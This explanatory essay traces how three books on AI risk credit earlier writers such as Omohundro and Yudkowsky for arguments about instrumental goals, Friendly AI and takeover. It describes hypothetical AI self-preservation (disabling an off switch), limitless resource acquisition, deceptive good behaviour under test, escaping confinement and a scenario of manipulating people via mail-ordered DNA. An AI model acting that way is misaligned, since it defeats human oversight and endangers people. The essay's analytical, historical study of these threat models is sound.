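# How Superintelligence, Life 3.0 and Human Compatible credit the people who made AI risk arguments before them

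## Which earlier writers could these books have drawn on, and where can a book give credit?

*Superintelligence* (2014), *Life 3.0* (2017) and *Human Compatible* (2019) are non-fiction books about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Their authors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all argue that machines more capable than people could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. Many readers first met the argument in one of these books, but it was not new. From 1988 to 2008, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist Vernor Vinge, the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute he helped to found and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward large parts of it between them.

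How much the three authors owe to these predecessors is open to dispute. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had dealt with both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, argued in a review article also titled *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky seemed to have expressed all of the big ideas in Bostrom's book earlier (Goertzel, 2015). He granted that Bostrom had added many detailed ideas of his own. Even if Goertzel is right that Yudkowsky wrote first, that doesn't establish whether Bostrom learned the ideas from him or told readers so.

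### The three books

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has fifteen chapters, which run from the history of AI, through "the kinetics of an intelligence explosion", to what people should do about it. Oxford University Press published the hardback in July 2014. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI, as well as philosophy. He was a professor at Oxford when the book came out, and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book is the most academic in form of the three, with endnotes, a bibliography and a partial glossary. In a later printing, the notes run to 58 pages and the bibliography to 24. This format suits readers who will put up with a long technical argument, though the book also became a *New York Times* bestseller.

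The other two are trade books, written for general readers rather than for scholars or courses. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. Knopf published his *Life 3.0* in 2017. It opens with a short story about a secret team whose AI takes over the world.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, from Viking in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain. Russell is a professor at Berkeley and, with Peter Norvig, wrote the AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. He says in the preface that he intends the book for a general audience, but hopes it will also convince AI specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions. Some of these colleagues thought the whole subject of AI risk was foolish.

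### The argument they share

In outline, the argument common to the three books has four steps:

1. Machines may come to surpass people in general intelligence.
2. Their goals need not be ours.
3. Most goals make it useful for a machine to survive and to gather resources.
4. People may lose control quickly, before they can correct a mistake.

The short summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) begins its argument with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves because humans have cleverer brains. Human fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Russell (2019) also writes of the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*.

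Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a clever machine won't necessarily be harmless. Russell instead shows how a goal can go wrong. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and the car does 180 miles an hour. The passenger adds that it must keep to the speed limit, and it swerves through the traffic to hold the maximum speed. Engineers can find and patch such faults in a car because the damage is local and they can test the car in simulators and with a human driver ready to take over. Russell worries about a system with global effects, for which nobody has a simulator or a second try.

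The step about survival and resources is the reason a badly chosen goal leads to conflict. A machine will fail at its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, meaning goals that help them achieve something else.

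The fear of a sudden loss of control goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a superior successor, which could do the same, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. If machines went from roughly human level to superintelligence in only days or weeks, known as a hard takeoff, nobody would have time to solve the control problem after the takeoff began.

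Bostrom's argument depends more on a fast takeoff than Russell's does. Russell grants that there is no obvious way to prove that an intelligence explosion must occur, and he gives an example in which it would not. If a 16 percent gain in intelligence yields a machine capable of a further 8 percent, which yields one capable of 4 percent, and so on, the process levels off at about 36 percent above the starting point. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, observed that Russell argues for a much weaker proposition than Bostrom does and does not assume a very fast takeoff. A predecessor whose main contribution was an account of explosive self-improvement therefore matters more to Bostrom's case than to Russell's, which would survive if machines improved slowly.

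### Five earlier sources

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* with Harvard University Press in 1988 and *Robot* with Oxford University Press in 1999. He forecast that machines would overtake people and displace them. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence and would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he thought people had very little choice about building them, because a culture that stopped growing would sooner or later fall to a plague, an asteroid or something else it was too weak to deal with.

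Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay for the point at which the creation of greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. He also gave a reason to doubt that anyone could keep such an intelligence confined. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, over a few years you would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set you free.

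Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never went to college, wrote the first version of his online essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. The essay, which Goertzel quotes at length, has an impatient tone. Yudkowsky estimates that the singularity will arrive in 2021 and adds that he would like to do it sooner. Goertzel, who knew him mostly online in those years, remembered him as more excited than frightened. The earliest essays are therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky had the argument about danger before anyone else. He contributed to that argument as he grew more impressed by how hard it would be to build what he named Friendly AI, advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Much of this work appeared on mailing lists, in blog posts and in online essays, which academic authors can easily read but may hesitate to cite.

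Yudkowsky led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it issued some of his work as technical reports. One of them, from 2004, contains his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Other people at the institute took up his programme, and a report number made the work look more like research. Because Yudkowsky wrote some of the reports himself, credit to him and to the institute overlaps. The organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, so a search for one name can miss work issued under the other. Russell cites Yudkowsky reports from 2004 under the old name and 2013 under the new one, without mentioning in either note that the two names refer to the same organisation.

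Steve Omohundro wrote "The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence" in 2007, though Russell lists the manuscript under 2008. In 2008 he published "The basic AI drives" in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which Goertzel co-edited. Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Of the five sources, his papers most closely match a single step of the shared argument, so his case is the easiest to check.

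### Proximate influences and distant forerunners

These five are all *proximate influences*, meaning recent writers, or a group, from whom Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell could have taken an argument directly. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a chapter on the ethics of AI that he wrote with Yudkowsky, published in the same year as *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 contribution on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Joint authorship proves that two people had the chance to exchange ideas, but not which of them a given idea came from.

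A *distant forerunner* is someone who made a similar point long before and whom the author could know only as a historical figure. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell cites an 1847 article by Richard Thornton, which he describes as the earliest known on existential risk from AI (a risk to the survival or the whole future of humanity). An author can credit many such forerunners without telling readers where he himself found the argument. A history that goes from Butler to Turing and then straight to the present may be correct in every entry but still leave readers unaware that anyone worked on the problem in the 1990s.

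The line between the two is not sharp. Russell quoted the central passage of Good's paper in full, directly from the source, more than fifty years after it was written. The five recent writers were also not always first. In 1970 Good warned that people might be unable to turn off the power, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program protects itself, gathers computing resources and fakes its own death. So an author who doesn't name Omohundro or Yudkowsky is not necessarily hiding the true inventor of the idea. The narrower question for each of the five is whether the author took the argument from that writer in its developed form, and whether he told his readers.

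### Where a book gives credit

The main text is the most visible place to give credit, because everyone who reads the page or listens to the audiobook comes across the name. Russell gives Good several paragraphs in his account of the intelligence explosion, and he quotes Moravec by name on the "unhuman superminds" of the future.

Endnotes reach fewer people. A reader of *Human Compatible* sees a small number at the end of a sentence and can't tell whether the note credits anyone. On page 141, Russell explains that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, but he names no source for the idea. He gives full credit only in an endnote on page 311, where he writes that the notion "is due to Stephen Omohundro".

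A bibliography lets a reader check in seconds whether an author cites Yudkowsky and how many of his works, but it doesn't show what the author took from them. Bostrom includes one, but Russell doesn't, so readers have to go through 25 pages of notes arranged by chapter to find out what he cites.

Authors mostly use acknowledgments to thank people for help with the book. Russell thanks his editors, his agent and early readers, including Tegmark. Authors sometimes credit ideas there too. Russell says he developed the book's main technical ideas with members of his research centre at Berkeley, and names several. Such thanks are good evidence of contact, but we can infer little from a missing name, since nobody thanks every writer they have read.

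The index of *Human Compatible* is an unreliable guide to whom Russell credits, because it leaves out the notes. Its page references stop at 295, and the notes begin on page 299. Moravec's entry gives only page 144, where Russell discusses him in the text, and omits page 312, where a note cites his two books. A person whom Russell names only in a note therefore has no entry, however strong the credit. The index has entries for Moravec, Good and Butler but none for Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Vinge or the institute, and these omissions do not show that Russell ignored them. Publishers differ on whether to index notes, so searching the indexes of all three books would not give a fair comparison.

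Readers could therefore disagree about the sources of *Human Compatible*, depending on which parts they check. Someone who reads only the pages on superintelligence would name Butler, Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Good, Moravec and Bostrom. Someone who also reads the notes would add Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the institute. Someone who checks only the index would wrongly report that Yudkowsky and Omohundro do not appear in the book.

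The wording of a credit matters as well as its place in the book. *Credit for origin* states that an idea came from someone, as when Russell writes "due to" or calls Good's paper "the original source" for the intelligence explosion. A *supporting citation* only backs up a claim or tells readers where to find more. For example, after his arithmetic about diminishing returns, Russell sends readers to Yudkowsky's 2013 report "for more discussion". That wording doesn't show whether he learned anything from the report or found it after he had finished the chapter.

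Some wordings leave unclear what an earlier writer is being credited with. In a note to his own principles for beneficial machines, Russell says that Yudkowsky made "the same point" in 2004. He thus acknowledges that Yudkowsky was earlier, but doesn't say whether he took the point from him. In the preceding note, Russell calls the parallel between his three principles and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics "entirely coincidental", a tongue-in-cheek denial of influence. He makes no such denial about Yudkowsky. Possessives can be ambiguous too. When Russell writes of "Bostrom's hard takeoff scenario", he may mean that Bostrom invented it, or only that Bostrom's version is the best known.

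The weakest form of credit acknowledges predecessors without naming them. In his first chapter, Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, and adds that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Although this acknowledgment is in the main text, only readers who already know the field will think of Yudkowsky and his institute.

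### Three explanations for the gaps

When an author leaves out a proximate influence, or names the person only in a note, there are three possible explanations. The first is *respectability management*, in which the author chose whom to name based on how the association would look to academics, reviewers or the public. The second is *independent derivation*, in which the author reached the argument without taking it from the earlier person and so had no influence to acknowledge. The third is ordinary citation habits, because trade-book authors keep names off the page, cite the version they have to hand, and stop giving sources for ideas that everyone in their circle already knows.

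These explanations can all be true at once, even for a single name. An author might work out an argument alone, learn later that someone had already published it, put that person in a note because his editor wants a clean page, and be content that a controversial name is not in the text. The explanations can be told apart only by comparing many names. If an author has used a professor's work and an amateur's in the same way, we would expect him to credit them differently if he is guarding his reputation, and to put both in the notes if he is merely following habit.

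## How do the three books credit Omohundro for the argument about instrumental goals?

The argument about instrumental goals in Steve Omohundro's papers reappears in all three books. Bostrom and Russell each credit him for it in a note rather than in the main text.

### What Omohundro argued

In "The basic AI drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. They will try to understand and improve themselves, clarify their goals and behave like the rational agent of economic theory. They will also protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and gather resources and use them efficiently. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he had listed only four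 drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

Omohundro's derivation rests on very few assumptions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the edited transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, he counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

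If such a system can alter its own software, it has a strong reason to look for faster algorithms, which would help with everything it does afterward. But a careless change could shift its goals, and by the standards of its present goals it would then behave badly for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to study itself closely and spell out its goals before it changes anything. Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent the system from modifying itself. It will treat any barrier around its code as another problem to solve, and if engineers give it an aversion to changing its code, it might build another agent to do the computations it can't do itself.

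The step to rationality comes from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising this quantity is open to exploitation. Omohundro's example is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, rather in New York than Chicago, and rather in Chicago than Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by his own standards.

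Rivals can make money from such a weakness, so competition tends to remove it, but only if somebody is already exploiting it. A self-improving AI could examine itself for every weakness, and Omohundro expected it to repair all those that didn't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would become a rational economic agent.

Omohundro derives the remaining drives by asking what such an agent would choose. An agent that loves books will guard its utility function, because if an arsonist rewrote it, the agent would go on to burn books, a terrible outcome by its current preferences. A robot whose utility function counts the games of chess it plays will act to stay on, because it can't add to the total once it is switched off. Nearly every goal is also easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy, and the agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting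 them.

Omohundro allowed exceptions in which an agent might have reason to change its utility function. The function might refer to its own stored contents, or storing part of it might take more resources than that part is worth. The agent might also adopt a taste for revenge and let an opponent see this, because a credible threat to retaliate can deter an attack. Omohundro credited the idea about revenge to Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom later thanked in *Superintelligence*.

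### What the chess robot shows

Omohundro opened both the paper and the talk with a robot built for the harmless purpose of playing chess. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tries to turn it off. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is slightly misleading, since the robot in his argument needs no hostility, fear of death, or built-in wish to survive. It tries to survive because it works out that it has to in order to play chess.

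*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems group, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is a good objection to an ordinary chess program, which can't represent an off switch, let alone plan to disable it, so Omohundro's example does not show that the chess computers of 2008 were dangerous. The objection is much weaker against the robot he described, because he assumed a system that can predict the effects of its actions in the world and do more than move pieces.

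It is harder to say how far the argument applies to real machines. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper as a forecast, separates the weak claim that AIs could develop such drives from the strong claim that they very likely would. The chess robot example is enough to support the weak claim, but the strong claim also requires that real systems come to resemble expected utility maximisers and that their designers fail to counteract the drives.

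### Bostrom's reworking

Bostrom first set out his own version in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. He reused its title and much of its text for chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*. The article pairs the orthogonality thesis with a more exact statement of instrumental convergence: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

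He lists five such goals:

- *Self-preservation*: an agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
- *Goal-content integrity*: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.
- *Cognitive enhancement*: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- *Technological perfection*: better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
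- *Resource acquisition*: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything.

Of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, technological perfection has the least precedent in Omohundro's list, although it overlaps with his drive to use resources efficiently. The other four correspond closely to drives Omohundro had already described. His talk had also covered two exceptions that Bostrom describes, in which an agent might drop part of its goals to save storage space or adopt a new goal so that others can trust or fear its commitments. Bostrom's article cites a 2010 work by Shulman for the point about commitments, so he may have learned of it directly from Shulman.

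Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro on some points, most clearly about rationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove nearly all its inconsistencies to avoid exploitation. Bostrom considers the same danger in the form of a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. He replies that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or refuses to bet, may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs. It may even gain, because consistency takes effort. He therefore includes cognitive enhancement in his list of instrumental goals only to the extent that it benefits the agent.

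He also gives survival a less central place than Omohundro did. A program that can copy itself or move to another body may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something with its goals continues. Keeping the same goals is therefore in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. He suggests that humans find this odd because survival is usually one of our final goals.

Bostrom takes the argument about resources well beyond the chess robot. A superintelligence without serious rivals could launch self-reproducing probes and colonise space in all directions, which would take few resources because each probe could build others. An apparently modest goal might not stop it. In a footnote to the article, Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking the count, as long as it has nothing better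 to do. He also gives exceptions: an agent with no easy way to obtain or use resources may find it not worth the trouble, and one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may have nothing left to colonise.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also puts the thesis to a new use. He argues that good behaviour under test is itself a convergent instrumental goal, because a hostile AI and a friendly one both benefit from release. Engineers therefore can't show that an AI is safe to release by watching it behave well in a closed environment. Omohundro had described machines that work around the barriers people set up but, at least in his talk, he did not describe one that behaves well until it is too strong to stop.

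### Where Bostrom names him

Bostrom's article credits Omohundro unusually fully. In the version on his website, the credit is at the foot of the page where he states the thesis. "Stephen Omohundro has written two pioneering papers on this topic," he writes. He then explains that he avoids the word "drive" because, though short and evocative, it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He notes that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. Bostrom adds that his treatment differs from Omohundro's in more substantial ways, "although the underlying idea is the same".

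With that wording, Bostrom credits Omohundro with being first and admits that the idea is shared. He doesn't quite credit Omohundro as his source, since he doesn't say that he got the idea from the papers, though he had plainly read them closely enough to argue with them. A reader of the article would have no reason to think that Bostrom claimed to have invented more than the name and the new formulation.

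The credit to Omohundro is harder to find in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom doesn't name him in the main text from the discussion of self-preservation to the end of chapter 7. He also doesn't include Omohundro among the sixty people he thanks for discussions that clarified his thinking, though he warns there that the influences on the book are "too many to fully document". Bostrom does mention Omohundro's paper in the book, according to the Utrecht blog post.

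In the book, the credit is probably in note 8, although Bostrom may have reworded it. The article's footnote on Omohundro is number 6, and number 7 belongs to a remark that a population of software agents might resemble a "functional soup". The same remark has note 9 in the book, and the notes after it closely follow the article's order. The book's notes begin on page 261, about 150 pages after the argument, so someone who reads or listens only to the main text of this part will take the five goals to be Bostrom's own discovery.

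### Russell's coffee robot

Russell approaches the argument through Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell replies that this may not work because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine sent to fetch coffee will understand that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it acquires the subgoal of disabling its off switch. The same goes for a machine curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

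From this Russell concludes that nobody has to build an instinct for survival into a machine. He considers Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, completely unnecessary. Money is another instrumental goal, and so are computing power, algorithms and knowledge, which the machine in the film *Transcendence* sets out to acquire. Russell thinks a machine would keep acquiring these without limit, which seems to make conflict with humans inevitable, even though the goals look harmless at first.

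The reasoning is Omohundro's, with coffee instead of chess. Omohundro later put it just as briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), arguing that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. Anyone stating an argument this simple will use much the same words, so the similarity between the two sentences is weak evidence that either man copied the other's phrasing.

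In the pages around the coffee robot, Russell names Turing, Asimov, Johnny Depp and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but he names Omohundro only in note 9 of the chapter. The coffee robot also appears in a *Scientific American* article, where it might even exterminate people who interfere with its errand. That passage gives no source for the reasoning, though magazine articles normally have no endnotes.

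### Does Russell's note give Omohundro too much?

Russell's statement in note 9 that the notion of instrumental goals is "due to" Omohundro is wrong if taken literally. Aristotle opened the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing things we want for their own sake from things we want for the sake of something else. AI researchers had been writing programs that break a goal into subgoals since the 1950s.

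Even the more specific idea of convergence has precedents in philosophy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people seek ever more power because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means they already have to live well. John Rawls based *A Theory of Justice* (1971) partly on "primary goods", which he described as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. Both wrote about humans, who already want to survive and to have possessions. Omohundro's contribution was to argue that machines without these wants would behave as if they had them, and to derive a set of such tendencies from a general account of rational agents.

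The note is fair as a statement about that argument, which is what Russell uses on the page. It also gives Omohundro stronger credit than Bostrom's "pioneering", because "due to" credits him with originating the idea. The note is less accurate as a description of Omohundro's wording. The word "instrumental" doesn't occur in the transcript of his 2008 talk, where he speaks of drives. Bostrom made instrumental goals the centre of his 2012 article, and Russell's terminology on page 141 is closer to Bostrom's.

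By 2013, Omohundro was using both vocabularies. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, published that year on his website Self-Aware Systems, he wrote of "instrumental subgoals" and said he called them drives because they appear in such a wide variety of systems. He also compared them to human and animal drives, the association Bostrom had wanted to avoid. So Russell could have picked up the term "instrumental" from either man, or from philosophy generally. But his note credits Omohundro with the whole notion, which is more than the history supports.

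### Tegmark's sheep

In chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, which is about goals, Tegmark imagines a robot in a computer game whose only aim is to bring sheep to safety before a wolf eats them. To score well, it has to avoid bombs, explore its surroundings for a shortcut, and pick up items that make it faster or let it shoot the wolf. Like the chess robot, the example shows how a goal can lead to subgoals it doesn't mention, in this case self-preservation, curiosity and the pursuit of resources.

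Tegmark is more doubtful than Omohundro or Bostrom that an AI would keep the same goals. He sees a tension between keeping a goal and improving its model of the world, because an AI that understands the world better may find that its original goal was confused. If he is right, an argument based on fixed goals becomes less secure as machines become more intelligent.

Tegmark could have learned the basic reasoning from Bostrom without reading either of Omohundro's papers. He is one of the sixty people Bostrom thanks for discussions, and *Superintelligence* came out three years before *Life 3.0*. That doesn't establish whether Tegmark credits Omohundro. Showing that he left Omohundro out would require evidence from both the chapter and its endnotes.

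### What is borrowed, and is "omitted" the right word?

The closest comparison is between Omohundro's version and those of Bostrom and Russell, who both cite him.

| | Omohundro | Bostrom | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Self-protection | Self-preservation, less basic than keeping the same goals | Disabling the off switch |
| Keeping the same goals | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | Not discussed with the coffee robot |
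| Thinking better | Self-improvement and rationality | Cognitive enhancement, where it pays | Better algorithms, more knowledge |
| Resources | Space, time, matter, free energy | The same, up to colonising space | Money and computing power |
| Example of a harmless goal | Playing chess | Calculating digits of pi, making paperclips | Fetching coffee |
| Credit to Omohundro | | "Pioneering papers", in a footnote to the 2012 article | "Due to", in an endnote |

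Russell borrows the argument almost unchanged and adds a better example. Bostrom borrows the central idea and most of the list, but he rebuilds the argument around a more cautious thesis. He says that many agents are likely to pursue these goals, whereas Omohundro made the claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom also explains more fully when an agent would have no reason to pursue them. He could have named Omohundro in the chapter without diminishing these contributions.

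Bostrom and Russell both kept Omohundro out of their main explanation of the argument, but neither omitted him entirely. Bostrom mentions Omohundro's paper in *Superintelligence* and had already discussed it in the article the chapter is based on. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives Omohundro more credit than he is strictly due. The charge that Tegmark omitted him from *Life 3.0* is unproven.

Later writers credit the argument differently. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* credits Omohundro with exploring the idea first and describes Bostrom as a later defender of it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether different ends have common means. In his abstract, he attributes the claim to Bostrom without mentioning Omohundro, and he cites *Superintelligence* for it.

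## How do they credit Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute?

Bostrom and Tegmark name Eliezer Yudkowsky in their main text, while Russell names him only in endnotes. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, gets less notice than he does. Bostrom and Russell mention it mostly as the publisher of reports.

Omohundro gave the three authors one step of their argument, but Yudkowsky's contributions are more varied. He named the research goal, proposed a way to define it, told a story about how an AI might take over, and supplied some of the terms for discussing how fast that could happen. The authors credit these contributions separately, some far more fully than others.

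### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. He capitalised "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term. The Singularity Institute, then about a year old, published the report in June 2001. Part of the report discusses how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's and which of those differences its designers could choose.

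He also used "conservative" in his own sense. For someone trying to make AI safe, the conservative assumption is that AI will arrive early and improve quickly, because a plan that relies on slow progress will fail if progress is fast. A forecaster may use the word for the opposite assumption.

In the main text of chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark clearly credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the term "friendly AI". He calls Yudkowsky an "AI-safety pioneer" and writes that any superintelligence we create should be friendly AI, which he explains as AI whose goals are aligned with ours. The credit covers only the term. Tegmark goes on to divide the problem into getting an AI to learn our goals, adopt them and keep them, which is simpler than the architecture Yudkowsky described in 2001. The sentence crediting Yudkowsky doesn't mention the institute, though Tegmark may mention it elsewhere in the book.

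Bostrom warns in his preface that once "unfriendly superintelligence" exists, it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences. He doesn't explain the word "unfriendly" or credit anyone for it, but this means little, because prefaces seldom have notes and the word is ordinary English. Still, it is a strangely mild word for a machine that might end human history, and Bostrom would hardly have chosen it if the people he talked to had not already been using the term "Friendly AI".

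Russell doesn't use Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI", so he has no need to credit him for it. He prefers "beneficial". Chapter 8 of *Human Compatible* is called "Provably Beneficial AI", and the index has no entry for friendly AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what a Friendly AI should aim for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presents his new answer as an update to the part of the theory that describes Friendliness. The tone is informal, and he writes that he expects the paper to stay current until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, then adds that the insight took two days.

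Under the proposal, the AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, instead of following moral rules written by programmers. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request but wouldn't give him what he wants. The AI would have to make the same correction for all of humanity, on much harder questions. The word "coherent" means that it would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

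Bostrom discusses this proposal at length in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, which is about how to choose an AI's final goal. He credits Yudkowsky with it in the main text and quotes his definition in full. He calls the definition rather poetic and notes that Yudkowsky did not claim to offer a blueprint.

He then gives Yudkowsky's reasons for the approach. Moral rules that seem right today might look as bad to later generations as slavery does to us, and an AI with fixed rules would hold everyone to them. Yudkowsky also argues that a small group of programmers has no right to settle humanity's future according to its own opinions. And rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if it would serve everyone's wishes no matter who built it.

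Bostrom adds a good deal of his own. He points to precedents in moral philosophy, especially ideal observer theories, which define the good as what a fully informed and impartial observer would favour. He asks whose wishes the AI should count, and he describes two alternatives, an AI that does whatever is morally right and one that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes only where that is morally permissible. But he keeps the original proposal separate from these additions, so a reader who skips the notes would still know that it was Yudkowsky's. None of the three authors credits him more fully for anything else.

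Russell acknowledges Yudkowsky in note 4 of chapter 7. The first of Russell's three principles is that a machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Russell says that Yudkowsky's notion "has the same general flavor" as this principle, because a superintelligent system could work out what humans collectively want. He also reports that Yudkowsky scorned anyone who hoped to write "Four Great Moral Principles" into an AI, and thought that doing so would certainly end in ruin.

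"Flavor" is a vague word, but Russell is right to claim only a resemblance between his first principle and Yudkowsky's proposal. Both men want the machine to discover what people want, and neither trusts programmers to write it down. But Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the points where they agree. Russell's machine starts out uncertain about the preferences people have now and learns about them from their behaviour. When people want different things, it has to make trade-offs between them, a problem Russell discusses in much of chapter 9.

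Russell cites the same 2004 report again in note 42 of chapter 9, where he discusses people who are uncertain or mistaken about their own preferences. Yudkowsky used the term "muddle" for these problems and for inconsistency. Russell writes that the term "has not, unfortunately, caught on".

### The mail-ordered DNA scenario

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI might take over the world. At first, human researchers do most of the work of improving it. Once it becomes better at this than they are, it improves itself. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and goals, and acts openly only when it is strong enough.

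A reader may wonder how a program with no body could do anything in the last stage. Bostrom answers with a scenario in a separate box, which he introduces as Yudkowsky's:

1. The AI learns enough about protein folding to design DNA whose proteins will do particular jobs.
2. It emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order and deliver it by courier.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives at least one person into mixing the contents of the vials.
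4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker next to the beaker.
5. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, until it has advanced nanotechnology.

The first step looks less fanciful now than it did in 2008, when critics asked how Yudkowsky could know that anyone would solve protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near superintelligent, has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins. However, it drew on the sequences of related natural proteins, which are less help in designing a protein unlike any found in nature.

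Bostrom follows Yudkowsky's wording closely and credits him with the scenario. He adds a connection to his chapter's list of the "superpowers" an AI would need. The first step of the scenario requires exceptional ability at technological research, and the third requires skill at manipulating people.

The scenario Bostrom quotes comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. The chapter is one of the few works by Yudkowsky that an academic author could cite from a university press book.

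### Takeoff speed

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how quickly machines would go from roughly human intelligence to something far greater. He distinguishes a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. To compare the forces involved, he writes the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

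Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In symbols, the equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance.

Suppose first that a team of fixed size does the work and that the work gets no harder. Then *O* and *R* are both constant, and intelligence rises in a straight line. Now suppose that the system does nearly all the work itself, so that *O* = *aI* for some constant *a*. If *R* stays constant, then

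d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*R*) × *I*,

and intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and growth is a straight line again. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, which also requires that the work not become harder as fast as the system becomes better at it.

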